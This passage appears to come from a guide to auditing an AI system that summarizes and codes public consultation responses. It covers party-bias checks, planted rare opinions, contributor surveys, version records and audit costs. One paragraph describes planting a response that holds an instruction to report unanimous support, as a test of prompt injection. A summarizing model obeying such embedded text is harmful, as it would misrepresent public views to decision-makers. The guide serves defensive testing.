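- "Newcomers' children have filled up our village school."

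The council adds 150 differently worded versions of each reason, about 3% of the total, so both should appear in the summary under its own rule. It then produces 20 summaries, shuffling the answers each time because some models give too little weight to those in the middle. Suppose the favourable reason appears in 19 summaries and the unfavourable one in 12. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance, but staff should try several more pairs before attributing it to politics, because one reason may be easier to summarize.

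They should also plant a single answer with a fact that could change the decision, such as flooding at the barracks. It would be a good sign if the fact survived all 20 runs, though the model could still be losing such an answer up to 14% of the time. Another planted answer can contain an instruction, such as one to report unanimous support. The Department for Transport is testing whether malicious responses can influence CAT in this way. All planted answers have to stay out of the data used for the published results.

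Invented answers are likely to be clearer than real ones, so the council should also ask contributors whether they recognize their view in the summary. It might invite 200 people, half chosen at random and half from those who gave uncommon reasons, with both parties well represented. It could ask them whether the summary includes their main reason and whether it misstates anything they said. Answers to a general question about satisfaction would reflect both the quality of the summary and how people feel about being in a minority.

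For a fair comparison, half of these people, chosen at random, should instead see a careful person's summary of the same answers. If people with rare views recognize themselves less often than others do in both summaries, the cause may be lack of space. If the gap appears only with the model's summary, the model is probably the cause. The results will still leave out people who ignore the invitation. The council also needs permission to contact respondents again.

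### Record the version and audit again

A result from one version of a system may not hold for the next. The Department for Transport had to rewrite CAT's prompts and evaluate them again whenever it changed models. McLaren and colleagues point out that companies can also alter or withdraw a model without notice. They recommend that researchers report the model's exact version and size, any compression, the full prompt, settings such as temperature, how they chose any examples, the hardware, and the time and energy used. The council should add its codebook, the date and every combination it tried.

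If the council keeps its hand-coded answers, it can run a new version of the system on them and recount the errors by party without any more human coding. New answers need another human check, because people may raise new reasons or express old ones in new ways. The Incubator for AI had to generate themes for the disability benefits consultation before it closed, so it had reviewers check another 200 responses per question afterwards. Consult's F1 on those responses was 0.849, although these reviewers also saw its codes.

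### What the audit costs

*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a UK government page about Consult, puts current spending on consultation analysis at about £20 million a year for around 500 consultations, or £40,000 each. It says that initial tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper. An audit would use up some of that saving, but probably not much. Reviewers who corrected Consult's codes typically spent about 20 seconds on each response. If coding blind takes a minute, the whole audit of the council's 5,000 answers would take roughly 65 hours of staff time:

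| Step | Failure it detects | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the figures and acceptable errors | Choosing a figure or excusing an error after seeing the results | 2 hours |
| Have three people code 400 answers blind | Anchoring, missing codes, readings that depend on the coder's politics | 20 hours |
| Count errors by party, code and direction | False or hidden gaps between parties, softened positions | 3 hours |
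| Swap party names in 100 answers | Codes that depend on the party instead of the answer | 4 hours |
| Try other models and prompts | Results that depend on a technical choice | 4 hours |
| Oversample one rare view and reweight | Missed minority views | 7 hours for each view |
| Trace claims to answers, and answers to claims | Invented, distorted or missing points | 5 hours |
| Compare stated frequencies with counts | Exaggerated or understated support | 1 hour |
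| Plant rare opinions | Lost minority views, uneven treatment of the two sides, hidden instructions | 8 hours |
| Ask 200 contributors | Summaries in which people don't recognize their view | 10 hours, plus a few minutes for each contributor |
| Record the version and rerun the saved sample | Errors that appear when the system changes | 1 hour for each change, more for new answers |
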